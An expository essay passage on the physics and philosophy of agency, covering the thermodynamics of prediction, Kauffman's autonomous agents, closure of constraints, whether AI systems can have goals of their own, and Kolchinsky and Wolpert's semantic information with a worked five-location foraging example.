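A feedback requirement excludes the rock and the convection cell. It also captures the dependence of a controller's action on the state of what it acts on, which the accounts based on dissipation missed. But feedback does not identify a goal. If Maxwell's demon let the slow molecules through where it now lets the fast ones through, the other chamber would warm up instead, with the same measurements and the same number of bits. In Toyabe's experiment, changing a few lines of code would send the particle down the stairs. The number γ does not identify a goal either, because it rates the controller only against the aim of saving work, which a physicist chose.

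An outside origin does not seem to disqualify a goal by itself, since natural selection shaped the bacterium's responses much as engineers shaped the thermostat's. But the bacterium uses what it senses to find the food that keeps its sensors working. In Toyabe's experiment, none of the 0.062kT that the particle gained went back to the computer, which would have run just as well if the particle had fallen.

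## Prediction and wasted energy

Maxwell's demon can benefit from a reading only while it is still true. Most systems respond to surroundings that keep changing, so part of what their state records soon goes out of date. Susanne Still, David Sivak and colleagues (2012) calculated how much energy this wastes in *The thermodynamics of prediction*. They concluded that a system with a memory must predict its surroundings to run as efficiently as possible. Ueltzhöffer (2020), in *On the Thermodynamics of Prediction under Dissipative Adaptation*, calls their result a powerful argument for the emergence of predictive "agents", provided that something pushes physical systems to be efficient.

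### Nonpredictive information

Imagine a molecule in an electric field that changes at random. The field is the signal, and it sets the energy of each of the molecule's possible states. Each time step has two parts. First the signal changes from x to x′ while the molecule stays in state s, and the resulting change in the molecule's energy is work done on it. Then the molecule relaxes, moving between states under the new signal and exchanging heat with surroundings at temperature T.

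Just before the signal changes, the molecule's state carries information about the present signal, called memory, and often some about the next one, called predictive information:

I_mem = I(s; x)

I_pred = I(s; x′).

The difference, I_mem − I_pred, is the nonpredictive information. Still and colleagues also call it "useless nostalgia".

To find its cost, they extend the free energy U − TS to systems out of equilibrium. Averaged over the possible signals, it is

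F = ⟨E⟩ − kT H(s|x),

where ⟨E⟩ is the average energy and H(s|x), in nats, is the uncertainty about the molecule's state for someone who knows the signal. When the signal changes, ⟨E⟩ rises by exactly the average work W, so

ΔF = W − kT [H(s|x′) − H(s|x)].

The dissipated work is W − ΔF, which leaves kT [H(s|x′) − H(s|x)]. Now H(s|x) equals H(s) − I_mem, and H(s|x′) equals H(s) − I_pred. Since the molecule has not moved, H(s) is the same in both and cancels:

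W_diss = kT (I_mem − I_pred).

This equality covers only the first half of each step. As the molecule relaxes toward equilibrium it loses more free energy, and on average it cannot gain any. Over a whole run, therefore,

total dissipated work ≥ kT × (sum of I_mem − I_pred over all steps).

The result holds for any random signal and arbitrarily far from equilibrium, provided that the molecule starts in thermal equilibrium, its next state depends only on its current state and the current signal, and it does not influence the signal. Landauer's minimum heat for erasing information rises by the same amount, so a memory driven by a changing signal can approach that minimum only if it predicts as well as possible.

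### Four signals

A system that perfectly copies a fair coin flip at every step has one bit of information about the present flip (I_mem = ln 2) and none about the next (I_pred = 0), so it loses kT ln 2 of energy each time someone flips the coin again. If someone flips the coin only once, the copy also predicts every later reading, and the system loses no energy.

Real copying usually takes more energy than this. Suppose a molecule has two states, and the one that matches the signal is lower in energy by 5kT. If the molecule relaxes fully before each change in the signal, it then matches the signal 99.3% of the time. The table gives its average losses per step, in units of kT.

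| Signal | Lost as the signal changes | Lost as the molecule relaxes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One coin flip, then constant | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reverses at random on one step in ten | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| A new coin flip at every step | 0.7 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| Reverses at every step | 0 | 4.9 | 4.9 |

A signal that always reverses is perfectly predictable, so the molecule's state carries as much information about the next value as about the present one. Yet this signal causes the most waste, because each reversal usually leaves the molecule in its high-energy state, and the molecule then drops back and releases the energy as heat. A suitable device could recover that energy as work. Being predictive is therefore necessary for a system with a memory to be efficient, but not sufficient.

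### How much of the waste the bound captures

Quenneville and Sivak (2018), in *Energy Dissipation and Information Flow in Coupled Markovian Systems*, studied two-state systems in a two-state environment that switches continually. They calculated what share of the total dissipation the nonpredictive information accounts for. If the system relaxes at rate k and the environment switches at rate κ, the share under weak driving is

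φ = 1/(1 + κ/k).

If the system relaxes ten times as fast as the environment switches, nonpredictive information accounts for at least 91% of the waste. If it relaxes at a tenth of the switching rate, the share can be as low as 9%. Stronger driving gave an equal or larger share at every rate tested.

Marzen and Crutchfield (2017), in *Prediction and Power in Molecular Sensors*, modelled an ion channel that opens when n signalling molecules bind to it at once. The concentration of these molecules switched between low and high at irregular intervals. With n = 2, nonpredictive information accounted for about 25% of the power the channel used. Marzen and Crutchfield note that nobody has proved the bound to be tight in general. Raising n improved the channel's prediction, but the improvement levelled off while power use grew roughly linearly, so they suggest that an n of about 5 may be preferable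 to 10 or more.

This kind of waste is probably a very small part of the total energy that whole organisms and computers lose. A person or a computer that gives off 100 watts loses as much energy every second as would be lost to about 3 × 10²² useless bits. The amounts are closer for single molecules. A molecule of ATP supplies about 20kT, as much energy as would be lost to 29 useless bits. *Information Thermodynamics of Agents* (Fiderer, Barth and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that ribosomes, which build a cell's proteins, do simple decoding with at most ten times Landauer's minimum energy, far better than any supercomputer. Still and colleagues point to motor proteins that are nearly 100% efficient, at least when a load has almost stalled them.

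The bound may therefore have influenced the evolution of molecular machines, but it only weakly explains why whole animals predict. Animals have other reasons to predict. Marzen and Crutchfield extend a result from gambling theory in which information about the next environment raises a population's long-run growth rate, whether or not it saves energy.

### Neural networks trained to save energy

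Some neuroscientists have looked for a link between efficiency and prediction in artificial neural networks, using a stand-in for energy. Ali, Ahmad and colleagues (2022), in *Predictive coding is a consequence of energy efficiency in recurrent neural networks*, showed networks of 784 units a series of handwritten digits in numerical order, with one pixel feeding each unit. Training adjusted only the connections between units, and minimized the average size of

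p + x,

where x is a unit's input from its pixel and p its input from other units. The networks came to send each unit a negative signal shaped like the next digit, which cancelled much of the image as it arrived. About 17 units in each network were responsible for improving these predictions as a series went on. When the researchers switched those units off, the improvement stopped.

This measure of energy is lowest when p = −x, so the training directly rewards predicting the pixels. Ali and colleagues concede that there is little or no difference here between saving energy and predicting the input. They regard the division of labour as emergent, with some units predicting and others signalling errors. They also fixed the strength of the pixel inputs, because otherwise the networks could have saved energy by ignoring the images.

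*Predictive remapping and allocentric coding as consequences of energy efficiency* (Nortmann, Sulewski and Kietzmann, 2025) applied the method to eye movements. The network received patches of a photograph in an order a person might look at them, together with the direction and length of each eye movement. It learned to cancel the patch that was about to appear, and in doing so developed units that encoded where in the whole picture the eye pointed. Disabling 22 of its 4,096 units, chosen because they encoded position, cut the correlation between its cancelling signal and the ideal one from 0.46 to 0.05. A separate model chose the eye movements, so this network predicted without acting.

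In *Energy optimization induces predictive-coding properties in a multi-compartment spiking neural network model*, Zhang, Chitic and Bohté (2025) added an energy penalty to a more realistic network that classified digits. The penalty was the mismatch within each neuron between signals from higher and lower layers, which is again close to a prediction error. With this penalty, the network could reconstruct its internal representation of an expected digit when no digit was shown, though its error rate rose from 1.8% to 2.4%. All three studies show that a simple penalty can produce elaborate predictions. But none of them measured energy in joules, so they give little support to the idea that saving physical energy would have the same effect.

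### The free energy principle

The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle makes a much broader claim, that any system with a suitable boundary can be described as inferring what lies outside it. The inference minimizes variational free energy, which *Constrained Hebbian Learning Supports Efficient Representational Allocation under Structural Constraints* (2026) describes as a tractable upper bound on sensory surprise. Surprise is −ln p, where p is the probability of the sensory input under a model. Unlike thermodynamic free energy, this quantity is a pure number and doesn't measure how much work a system can do. The boundary, called a Markov blanket, is a set of states. Once those states are known, the inside carries no further information about the outside. Raja and colleagues, whose objection Pearson (2026) summarizes in *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating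 Gray–Scott Spots?*, argue that anyone who draws the boundary after the fact can redescribe any dynamics as inference, so the principle covers too much. In reply, *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) says that the principle, as formulated for steady states, applies only to a "particular" class of objects that interact weakly or sparsely with their surroundings. This restriction answers the objection but may exclude organisms. Aguilera, Millidge and Tschantz (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, examined simple linear systems and found that the principle requires a symmetry between perception and action that is highly unusual in living things. Pearson tested the boundary condition on simulated chemical spots that grow, divide and die. Holding constant the flow of chemicals across a spot's edge should have made inside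 and outside independent, but it increased their dependence by 73%. Holding constant the concentrations at the edge removed only about a fifth of the dependence.

### From efficiency to agency

The simplest way to avoid useless memory is to have no memory. If a system's state is independent of the signal, I_mem and I_pred are both zero and the system wastes nothing by this measure. Still and colleagues restrict their conclusion to systems with some memory, arguing that many biological functions require a correspondence with the environment. They therefore assume the function without explaining where it comes from.

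Ueltzhöffer tries to explain why driven systems would become efficient at all. This seems to conflict with England's equation, which implies that outcomes with reliably high dissipation are more likely, other things being equal. In Ueltzhöffer's account, a structure such as a flame opens a route by which energy can dissipate, but it must also take enough work from the flow to maintain itself. Because the structure is itself out of equilibrium, it provides a smaller supply of free energy that another structure can use. The supply shrinks at each level, while the work needed for upkeep may not. A flame, on this view, has energy to spare and doesn't need to predict, but structures high in the hierarchy can last only if they use the available work very efficiently, and prediction helps if the supply varies in a regular way. These structures still dissipate more energy than if nothing had formed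 there.

This argument holds only if the margin between energy supply and upkeep narrows at each level, which Ueltzhöffer considers likely but does not prove. It also assumes that structures become efficient by predicting better, though they might do so by remembering less. Ueltzhöffer did not run any simulations, but describes some that could test the idea, in which the energy supply varies in a learnable pattern and barely covers a structure's upkeep.

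A system can predict well without using its predictions. A compass needle closely follows a slowly turning magnet beside it, so the needle's direction predicts where the magnet will point a moment later. The needle wastes little energy, but it is not an agent. Djordjevic (2026), in *Intelligence as Useful Structure*, argues that the bound gives a reason to discard useless memory but does not by itself produce control, and that a system that perfectly tracks irrelevant fluctuations is not intelligent. The bound also does not identify a system's goal, because it counts every predictive bit equally, whether or not the system needs it to survive.

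Once a system can influence its signal, efficiency may even favour forgetting. Fiderer and colleagues consider agents in a minimal sense, meaning any device with a finite memory that receives symbols and sends symbols back. If A is the symbol it sends, S the symbol it receives in return and M its memory in between, the average work it can extract per step, in units of kT ln 2, is at most

H(A|M) − H(S|M).

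The device extracts energy by turning predictable symbols into random ones. If its actions don't affect what it receives, the most efficient devices are predictive, as Still and colleagues' result would suggest. Suppose a 1 is always followed by a 0, and a 0 is followed by either symbol with equal probability. A device that remembers the last symbol can extract 0.33 units per step, while a device without memory can extract only 0.08.

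Now suppose sending 0 always brings back 0, while sending 1 brings back 0 or 1 with equal probability. Remembering the last action helps to predict the reply. But a device that remembers it exactly has H(A|M) = 0, so it cannot extract any work on average. A device with no memory that sends 0 at random about 71% of the time extracts 0.27 units per step, the most any device can. Fiderer and colleagues prove that no device in this environment, whatever the size of its memory, can be both as predictive and as efficient as possible.

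## Kauffman's autonomous agents: self-reproduction and work cycles

Kauffman (2003), in *Molecular autonomous agents*, defines an autonomous agent as a system that can reproduce itself and carry out at least one thermodynamic work cycle. He counts a bacterium swimming toward sugar as an agent because it reproduces and burns fuel to turn its tail.

### Work cycles

In a work cycle, a system does work and then returns to its starting state. Kauffman's model for this is the ideal heat engine of the French engineer Sadi Carnot. A piston encloses gas in a cylinder, which can touch a hot body at temperature T₁, a cold body at T₂, or neither.

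1. Touching the hot body, the compressed gas expands and pushes the piston out, taking in heat as it does so.
2. Touching neither body, the gas goes on expanding and cools to T₂.
3. Touching the cold body, the gas gives off heat while an outside push compresses it.
4. Touching neither body, the gas heats up to T₁ as the push continues.

It takes less work to compress a cool gas than a hot gas delivers when it expands. If the gas has N molecules and its volume grows by a factor r in the first step, the net work per cycle is

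W = Nk(T₁ − T₂) ln r.

For a single molecule whose available volume doubles, the first step yields kT₁ ln 2 of work, as in Szilard's engine, and the third step uses kT₂ ln 2.

Kauffman adds a handle to the cylinder to show that something has to move the cylinder at the right moments. In a real engine, gears and rods do this. A cannonball that knocks over a steel beam, which tips a lever, also does work, but only once, because someone then has to reload the cannon and stand the beam up again. An engine can repeat its cycle because it links the expansion, which happens by itself, to the recompression, which doesn't.

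### Work and constraints

Physicists define work as force acting through a distance. Kauffman prefers the chemist Peter Atkins's description of work as the constrained release of energy into a few degrees of freedom, or independent ways of moving. In a cylinder fitted with a piston, gas molecules fly in all directions, but the piston can move along only one line. Without the cylinder, the gas would spread out without pushing the piston. Making the cylinder also took work. Constraints are usually needed to produce work and are usually themselves produced by work, but Kauffman allows that a constraint can also form when a system drops to a lower energy.

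Cells make their own constraints, whereas people make an engine's cylinders. A cell does work to produce lipid molecules, which then form a membrane on their own. Suppose two small molecules in the cell, A and B, can react in three different ways. Entering the membrane changes how they move, which raises the energy barriers to some of the reactions and lowers others. The cell also does work to join amino acids into an enzyme that speeds up just one of the reactions, A + B → C + D, so that reaction releases most of the energy. A molecule of D may then drift across the cell and open a channel in the membrane, letting in ions that set off more building. The cell continues in this way until it has built a rough copy of itself. Kauffman says that none of the concepts of matter, energy, entropy or information describes this kind of organization, and that he knows of no mathematics that does.

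### A molecular agent on paper

In *Autonomous Agents*, a chapter of the book *Investigations* (2000), Kauffman designed a simple chemical system that would meet the definition. Its reproducing part is a DNA strand of six bases, CCCGGG. The strand lines up two shorter strands and joins them:

GGG + CCC → CCCGGG.

The sequence is its own complement, so the product is another copy of the original. The chemist Günter von Kiedrowski had already made a six-base strand that copies itself. On its own, such a reaction can only lower free energy, and it stops at equilibrium.

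Kauffman therefore coupled it to a fuel, pyrophosphate (PP), which releases energy when it splits into two phosphates:

PP → P + P.

The six-base strand links the two reactions, so the energy from the fuel pushes the copying past its equilibrium. This corresponds to the engine's power stroke. The system then has to restore its fuel. An electron, e, absorbs light and reaches an excited state, e*. When it falls back, it gives up energy that rejoins the phosphates, with the CCC strand as the catalyst:

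e + light → e*

e* + P + P → e + PP.

Two further couplings act as the gears. Free phosphate binds to the six-base strand and makes it work faster, so copying accelerates once it has begun. Pyrophosphate inhibits its own production, so refuelling starts only when the fuel runs low. The work cycle is the continual circulation of phosphate from PP to P + P and back.

Kauffman and four colleagues simulated the system using equations with thirteen adjustable constants. They assumed a steady supply of short strands and light, and steady removal of the product. The system reproduced more efficiently than the copying reaction alone. For some values of the constants, the fuel level rose and fell repeatedly, much as the gas in an engine expands and contracts. If all the reactions ran backward, the strands would break up and the electron would emit light, making the system, in Kauffman's words, "a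 flashlight". The researchers also assumed that the molecules stay close together. In a dilute solution they would react very slowly, so a real version would need a container or a surface.

Kauffman's definition excludes some molecules that copy themselves. Reza Ghadiri's laboratory made a peptide of 32 amino acids that copies itself by joining two fragments, 15 and 17 amino acids long. This reaction only lowers free energy, so the peptide performs no work cycle and is not an agent. England's minimum heat for replication, by contrast, applies to both the peptide and the bacterium.

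### Flames, mules and factories

A flame can spread from candle to candle, which is reproduction of a sort, but it has no work cycle, because nothing turns the burnt wax back into fuel. A car engine and a hurricane both have work cycles, but they don't meet Kauffman's definition either, because they don't reproduce. The hurricane's cycle is roughly Carnot's. Its air takes up heat from the sea, expands as it rises, loses heat at high altitude and sinks again.

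A large wildfire is harder to exclude. It can lift enough moist air to create a thunderstorm, and the lightning sometimes starts new fires. On a loose reading, this fire reproduces and runs a heat engine that helps it reproduce. Kauffman could reply that the fire does not build anything like an enzyme to direct the next release of energy, but the two-part definition does not require that.

The definition may also be too strict, since almost all mules are sterile, yet they find food and avoid danger. A mule's cells do divide, but that would make the cells agents, not the mule. Kauffman does have a reason to care about reproduction, which is that it helps explain how organisms came to know what to measure. Maxwell's demon lacks this knowledge. If it took a single photograph of every molecule in two chambers, one hot and one cold, it would not learn how fast the molecules were moving, and so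 would learn nothing about where it could extract work. Organisms make useful measurements because natural selection could spread any mutation that let one of them detect and use a new source of energy. This is a good explanation, but it requires only that the mule's ancestors reproduced.

Viruses reproduce with the ribosomes and energy of the cells they infect. Some viruses that infect bacteria have a motor that packs DNA into their shells, but it runs on the host's ATP. So whether a virus performs its own work cycle depends on whether one draws the boundary around the virus or around the infected cell. Kauffman claims only that his definition of an autonomous agent fits free-living organisms.

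A factory whose robots built a complete second factory would satisfy both of Kauffman's conditions, even if it made only what its owners had ordered. Kauffman accepts that agents can be artificial, and in 2003 he expected people to make chemical ones within perhaps 10 to 20 years. López-Díaz and Gershenson report that nobody can yet build a fully autonomous cell from scratch. Kauffman does not know whether galaxies, or patterns of light that copy themselves inside a laser, could be agents.

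Kauffman (2002) wrote of his definition of an autonomous agent, "But of course I'm not sure of my answer," and asked readers of *What Is Your Question?* whether there was a better one. In *The Adjacent Possible*, Kauffman (2003) adds that definitions are useful or useless, not true or false, and that this one fits all free-living cells "excepting weird special cases". He also concedes that he moves from physical facts to a system with interests of its own by definition, so he offers no argument here to someone who doubts that a bacterium acts on its own behalf.

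### Closure of constraints

In 2006 Kauffman and the philosopher Philip Clayton extended the definition. *Propagating Organization* (Kauffman, Logan and colleagues, 2006) lists the additions: an agent must build a boundary around itself, distinguish food from poison ("yum" from "yuck"), and have at least one choice of action, such as whether to flee. The wildfire fails the first requirement and probably the others.

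Montévil and Mossio (2015), in *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*, made the circle of work and constraints more precise. Consider a process that turns A into B on a time scale τ. C is a constraint on it if

- the process goes differently with C than without it, and
- the features of C that make the difference remain unchanged by the process on that time scale.

An enzyme is a constraint because it speeds up a reaction and comes out intact. Fuel is not, because the reaction uses it up.

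Over longer periods constraints wear out, and something has to replace or repair them. C₁ depends on C₂ if C₂ constrains a process that produces the relevant features of C₁. For example, enzymes depend on ribosomes because ribosomes build them and are not used up in the process. A set of constraints is closed if every member depends directly on another member, every member helps to produce another, and the set cannot be split into two closed sets. Suppose C₅ helps to produce C₄, C₄ produces C₃, C₃ produces C₂, and C₂ produces both C₁ and more C₄. Then C₂, C₃ and C₄ form a closed set. C₁ is outside it because it produces nothing, and C₅ is outside it because nothing in the system produces it. The closed set still needs a supply of energy and matter.

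By this standard the water cycle is not closed. Seas, clouds and rivers turn into one another, but Montévil and Mossio argue that they do not constrain one another. A candle flame also seems to fail, since the wick guides the wax for a while but the flame never rebuilds the wick. A convection cell comes closer, because the rolling pattern steers the liquid and the moving liquid maintains the pattern. But this looks like one constraint that sustains itself, and closure requires at least two. Mossio and Bich (2017), in *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, consider closure highly unlikely in non-biological systems, but say it remains controversial whether such systems have a simpler form of self-determination.

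Closure fits the mule better than Kauffman's definition does, because a mule repairs its body throughout its life whether or not it can breed. Closure can also explain goals. On this view, the goal of the whole is to keep the closed set going, and a part's function is what it does to help maintain the rest. A heart pumps blood and makes sounds, but only the pumping is a function, because the sounds don't help maintain the rest of the body.

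Nobody has a complete list of the constraints in any organism, so Montévil and Mossio apply the term to the largest closed set in the available description. A system is either closed or not, whereas later proposals measure how much information a system uses to maintain itself. They also say that a closed system need not be an organism. The self-copying factory would be closed if its machines made and repaired one another.

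López-Díaz and Gershenson add further requirements to closure. They start from the biochemist Jan-Hendrik Hofmeyr's model of the cell, called an (F, A)-system. F stands for fabrication, such as linking amino acids into a chain, and A for assembly, such as the folding of that chain into a working enzyme. Genes also help build the machinery that reads them, which is called semantic closure. Hofmeyr's model does not include time, so López-Díaz and Gershenson add the different speeds at which constraints act, decay and form again. They then remove relations from the model one by one to see which abilities remain, and distinguish four conditions.

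| Condition | What the system does |
|---|---|
| Autonomy | Regenerates its own constraints while taking in matter and energy |
| Goal-directedness | Tends to maintain what it needs to stay viable |
| Agency | Anticipates, and adjusts its interactions with its surroundings accordingly |
| Open-endedness | Rebuilds its own sensors, means of action and norms, and so changes what counts as viable |

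A cell that repaired itself but never anticipated anything would be autonomous but not an agent. The compass needle predicts the movement of a nearby magnet, but it is not an agent either, because it does nothing to regenerate itself. López-Díaz and Gershenson propose experimental signs of these abilities but call the list provisional.

### Machines that do not build themselves

Kauffman later used closure to argue that AI systems cannot have goals of their own (Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman, 2022, *How Organisms Come to Know the World*).

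1. To have a goal, a system must want something, and to want something it must have needs.
2. To choose a goal, it must also be autonomous, meaning that its behaviour comes at least partly from its own internal organization. It does not have to be conscious.
3. This kind of autonomy requires closure: the system must make, maintain and repair itself.
4. AI agents are algorithms that turn inputs into outputs, and they do not make themselves. Putting the algorithm in a robot does not change this.
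5. AI agents therefore have no goals of their own.

*Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry* (2023) likewise concludes that artificial agents are not proper agents and will not become them. Roli and colleagues also argue that algorithms cannot discover new uses for objects, because nobody can list all the uses in advance, and therefore cannot achieve true general intelligence. A sufficiently inventive program would refute this claim about ability, but not the argument about goals, which does not depend on how well the program performs.

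A commenter in *Thoughts on paper how organisms come to know the world*, a LessWrong discussion, disputes the second premise, pointing out that language models have plenty of internal history in the weights they learned during training and in the text they are currently processing. This shows that their behaviour depends on more than the latest input, but a defender of closure can answer that a system can have memory without having needs.

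The first and third premises are more vulnerable. The biologist Daniel McShea analyses wanting as a kind of feedback that keeps a system heading toward a goal, which would not require self-manufacture. Roli and colleagues trace wanting to the way organisms are organized, a position between McShea's and those that link wanting to consciousness. But people with artificial hearts depend on a part that their bodies did not make and cannot repair, and they want much the same things as before. A bacterium that a technician supplied with ready-made enzymes could also keep swimming toward sugar.

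The phrase "goals of its own" may mean goals that arise from a system's needs, or goals that the system itself pursues. Hamidi and Deacon (2026) examine where goals come from in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*. In reinforcement learning, which trains a program by rewarding it, an engineer supplies the reward, while an organism's goals ultimately serve its persistence and replication. This difference supports the view that a chess program has nothing at stake. In *The FEP and Artificial Agency*, Kiverstein et al. (2022) treat the difference as an engineering problem, asking how to build artificial agents that are the source of their own needs and goals.

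The chess program may still pursue a goal, since it adapts its moves to its opponent's and keeps working toward checkmate. Organisms also pursue goals that self-maintenance does not determine, as when a person goes on hunger strike. If a self-copying factory built, powered and repaired the computers running the program, the factory as a whole could satisfy closure, but the program would still choose the same moves.

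## Semantic information: definition and a computed example

Closure of constraints leaves out the information a system has about its surroundings. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency and non-equilibrium statistical physics*, propose a graded measure that depends on this information. They define semantic information as the part of a system's information about its environment that it needs to keep existing. They call correlation of any kind, useful or not, syntactic information. A bacterium's internal chemistry might carry information about where the sugar is and about the colour of the dish. If losing the information about colour would make no difference to the bacterium's survival, only the information about sugar is semantic.

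### Where the goal comes from

Information is useful only for some purpose, so a measure of useful information needs a goal. Economists and engineers usually assign one to the system they study. For example, if a trader wants money, an economist can calculate the value of information about tomorrow's share prices. Kolchinsky and Wolpert grant that this approach is productive, but they object that the information then has meaning for the scientist who chose the goal, rather than for the system.

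Others take the goal from evolutionary history, an approach called teleosemantics. A frog snaps its tongue at small black spots. Natural selection favoured this response because such spots were often flies, so on this account the spot means a fly. *Meaning = Information + Evolution* (Rovelli, 2016) likewise defines meaning by combining correlation with natural selection. Appealing to history makes failure easy to explain, because something can have a function it is unable to perform. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, a defective pineal gland can have the function of secreting melatonin even if it cannot secrete any.

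But two physically identical creatures can have different histories. If a laboratory assembled an exact copy of the frog, the copy would catch flies just as well, although it would have no evolutionary history. Supporters of teleosemantics tend to accept that two such creatures can represent different things. Kolchinsky and Wolpert want a measure that depends only on how a system and its environment behave, so that it also applies to protocells, artificial organisms and a sample from another planet.

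They therefore take self-maintenance as the goal. Quanta Magazine's *How Life (and Death) Spring From Disorder* (2017) gives an early version of their idea. A bacterium that reliably swims toward food, whether left or right, does better than one that swims at random. The correlation between its movement and the food's location helps it stay out of equilibrium, which for a bacterium means staying alive.

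### Measuring existence

A researcher who wants to apply the definition first makes three choices:

- how to divide the world into a system X and an environment Y
- a timescale τ, such as an hour or a year
- a starting distribution p(x₀, y₀), which gives the probability of each combination of system and environment at time 0.

The distribution is necessary because mutual information is defined over many possible cases, not for a single bird in a wood. The timescale has to suit the system, and for humans Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest one between 100 milliseconds (the fastest reaction time) and 100 years.

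Next comes the viability function, a number for how well the system is continuing to exist. They use negative Shannon entropy,

V = −H(X_τ) = Σ p(x_τ) log₂ p(x_τ).

If each x is a macrostate, the total entropy also includes the average entropy inside the macrostates, as it did for the chess set and the molecules in its wood.

The reason for using entropy is that a living system has to stay within a small set of states. One estimate puts the number of ways of arranging the atoms in an *E. coli* at about 2⁴⁶⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ times the number that make a living cell. If the system has N possible states and n of them are viable, then approximately

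probability of being viable ≤ (log₂ N − H) / (log₂ N − log₂ n).

Suppose N is 2¹⁰⁰ and n is 2¹⁰. A system with an entropy of 55 bits can be viable at most about half the time, and one with an entropy of 91 bits at most about a tenth of the time.

Low entropy does not guarantee viability, because the system might be confined to a small set of nonviable states. It does not guarantee that the system keeps its identity either. Kolchinsky and Wolpert point out that a human and a rhinoceros both have low entropy, so this measure would not count a person turning into a rhinoceros as a loss of viability. They consider using the probability of being in a viable state instead, but nobody can list the viable states of even a bacterium. Distance from thermal equilibrium is another candidate, but it fails for a convection cell, which has no equilibrium state to compare it with because it exchanges heat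 with a hot plate and a cold one.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge that the scientist chooses the viability function, much as an economist chooses what a trader wants. They defend their choice of function by saying that the same one should apply to every physical system, from a rock to a galaxy, and that a system must nearly always exist to achieve anything else. They add that it may be possible in principle to derive the function from a system's dynamics. In 2025, Bartlett and colleagues, including Kolchinsky, went further and described viability as a property that emerges from the dynamics, such as a system's ability to avoid a deathlike state that it could not leave.

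### Scrambling the correlations

To find out whether the information matters, the researcher compares two runs of the same dynamics. The first starts from the actual distribution. The second starts from

p̂(x₀, y₀) = p(x₀) p(y₀),

in which every system and every environment is as common as before, but chance alone pairs them. The viability value of information is the difference between the two runs at time τ:

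ΔV = V(actual) − V(scrambled) = H(scrambled) − H(actual).

Kolchinsky and Wolpert illustrate this with three thought experiments. In the first, someone swaps rocks between fields and waits a year. The rocks are no more likely to crumble into dust than before, so the value is very low.

The second example is hurricanes over the Caribbean in summer, with a timescale of an hour. This is a harder case than the rock because a hurricane depends on the flow of heat from warm water to cold air. But scrambling only moves each hurricane to another place in the distribution, and all those places have warm water and cold air. An hour later, the hurricanes are about as viable as they would have been without scrambling, because they need a warm sea but don't need to match the particular sea beneath them.

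The third concerns birds that have hidden food around a forest and remember where. Scrambling puts each bird in a random environment, where its memories no longer match the hiding places. Over a year, more of the birds starve, so the value is high. The result depends on the timescale, since a misplaced bird would probably survive the first hour.

### Separating useful bits from useless ones

Scrambling all of a system's information about its environment shows that some of it matters, but not which part. Suppose food is in one of two places with equal probability, and a system's state records which. The system also has 1,000 bits of information about its environment that have no effect on its survival. Its mutual information with the environment is 1,001 bits, of which only the bit about the food is semantic.

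To find that bit, the researcher scrambles the correlations selectively. A coarse-graining function φ sorts the possible environments into groups, and the system keeps only its information about the group:

p̂(x₀ | y₀) = p(x₀ | φ(y₀)).

For the birds, this would mean swapping them between forests in the same group but never between groups. The scrambling ranges from none, when every environment has its own group, to complete, when all environments share one. For each grouping, the researcher reruns the dynamics and records how much information remains after the scrambling and how viable the system is at time τ. The highest viability at each level of information gives the information/viability curve.

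The optimal intervention is the grouping that preserves the least mutual information while leaving viability at its actual value. Any further scrambling would change the system's viability, so all the remaining information is semantic. This gives the amount of stored semantic information,

I_sem = I(X₀; φ(Y₀)) for the optimal φ.

Semantic efficiency is the useful share of the total,

η = I_sem / I(X₀; Y₀),

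which lies between 0 and 1. The semantic content of a system's state x₀ is the probability distribution over environments, given x₀, that remains under the optimal intervention. For the bird, it would include the probabilities of different hiding places, given the state of its brain.

Sometimes more than one grouping is optimal. If a bird remembers two equally good stores of food but has time to reach only one, either memory is enough. Scrambling one makes the other indispensable, so the bird's semantic content depends on which memory the researcher scrambles first.

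Finding the optimal intervention is straightforward only in small models. There are 52 ways to group five environments, but more than 50 trillion ways to group twenty.

The final quantity, the thermodynamic multiplier, compares the benefit of information with its cost:

κ = ΔV / I(X₀; Y₀).

The denominator measures what the system gives up, because acquiring each bit takes at least kT ln 2 of work that could otherwise have removed one bit of entropy from the system. Kolchinsky and Wolpert give the example of a hamburger that contains a million joules of free energy and is in one of two places. A system that has time to visit only one place gains half a million joules on average from knowing where the hamburger is. At 300 kelvin, one bit of information therefore provides enough energy to remove up to 1.7 × 10²⁶ bits of entropy.

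The energy actually used may exceed the minimum, and something other than the system may supply it. The calculation also ignores any energy that binds the system to its environment. Kolchinsky and Wolpert are unsure whether this omission is always justified, because scrambling a system and environment that interact strongly could itself add or remove a lot of energy.

### Five places to look for food

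They calculated all these quantities for a simple model. Food is equally likely to be in any of five locations in a row. An agent starts in location 3 with a target, which is its information about where the food is. Initially the target is always correct. The agent moves toward its target and eats if it comes within one location of the food. It starts with five units of satiation and loses one at each step, and eating restores its satiation to five. At zero it enters a "dead" macrostate with an internal entropy of 100 bits, and its chance of escaping is about 10⁻³⁴.

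The target matches the food exactly, so the mutual information is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. Much of this is useless. If the food is in location 2, 3 or 4, the agent can eat without moving, and it makes no difference which of the three is correct. The optimal intervention therefore puts those locations in one group and leaves locations 1 and 5 on their own. The groups have probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, so the semantic information is

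I_sem = 0.2 log₂(1/0.2) + 0.6 log₂(1/0.6) + 0.2 log₂(1/0.2)

= 0.46 + 0.44 + 0.46 = 1.37 bits,

after rounding. The other 0.95 bits only distinguish between locations 2, 3 and 4.

The same grouping determines the content of each target. Target 1 means that the food is in location 1. Target 2 means only that the food is in location 2, 3 or 4, with equal probability, because the agent's survival does not depend on anything more precise. Target 1 carries 2.32 bits of semantic information and target 2 carries 0.74 bits. The average over all five targets is again 1.37 bits.

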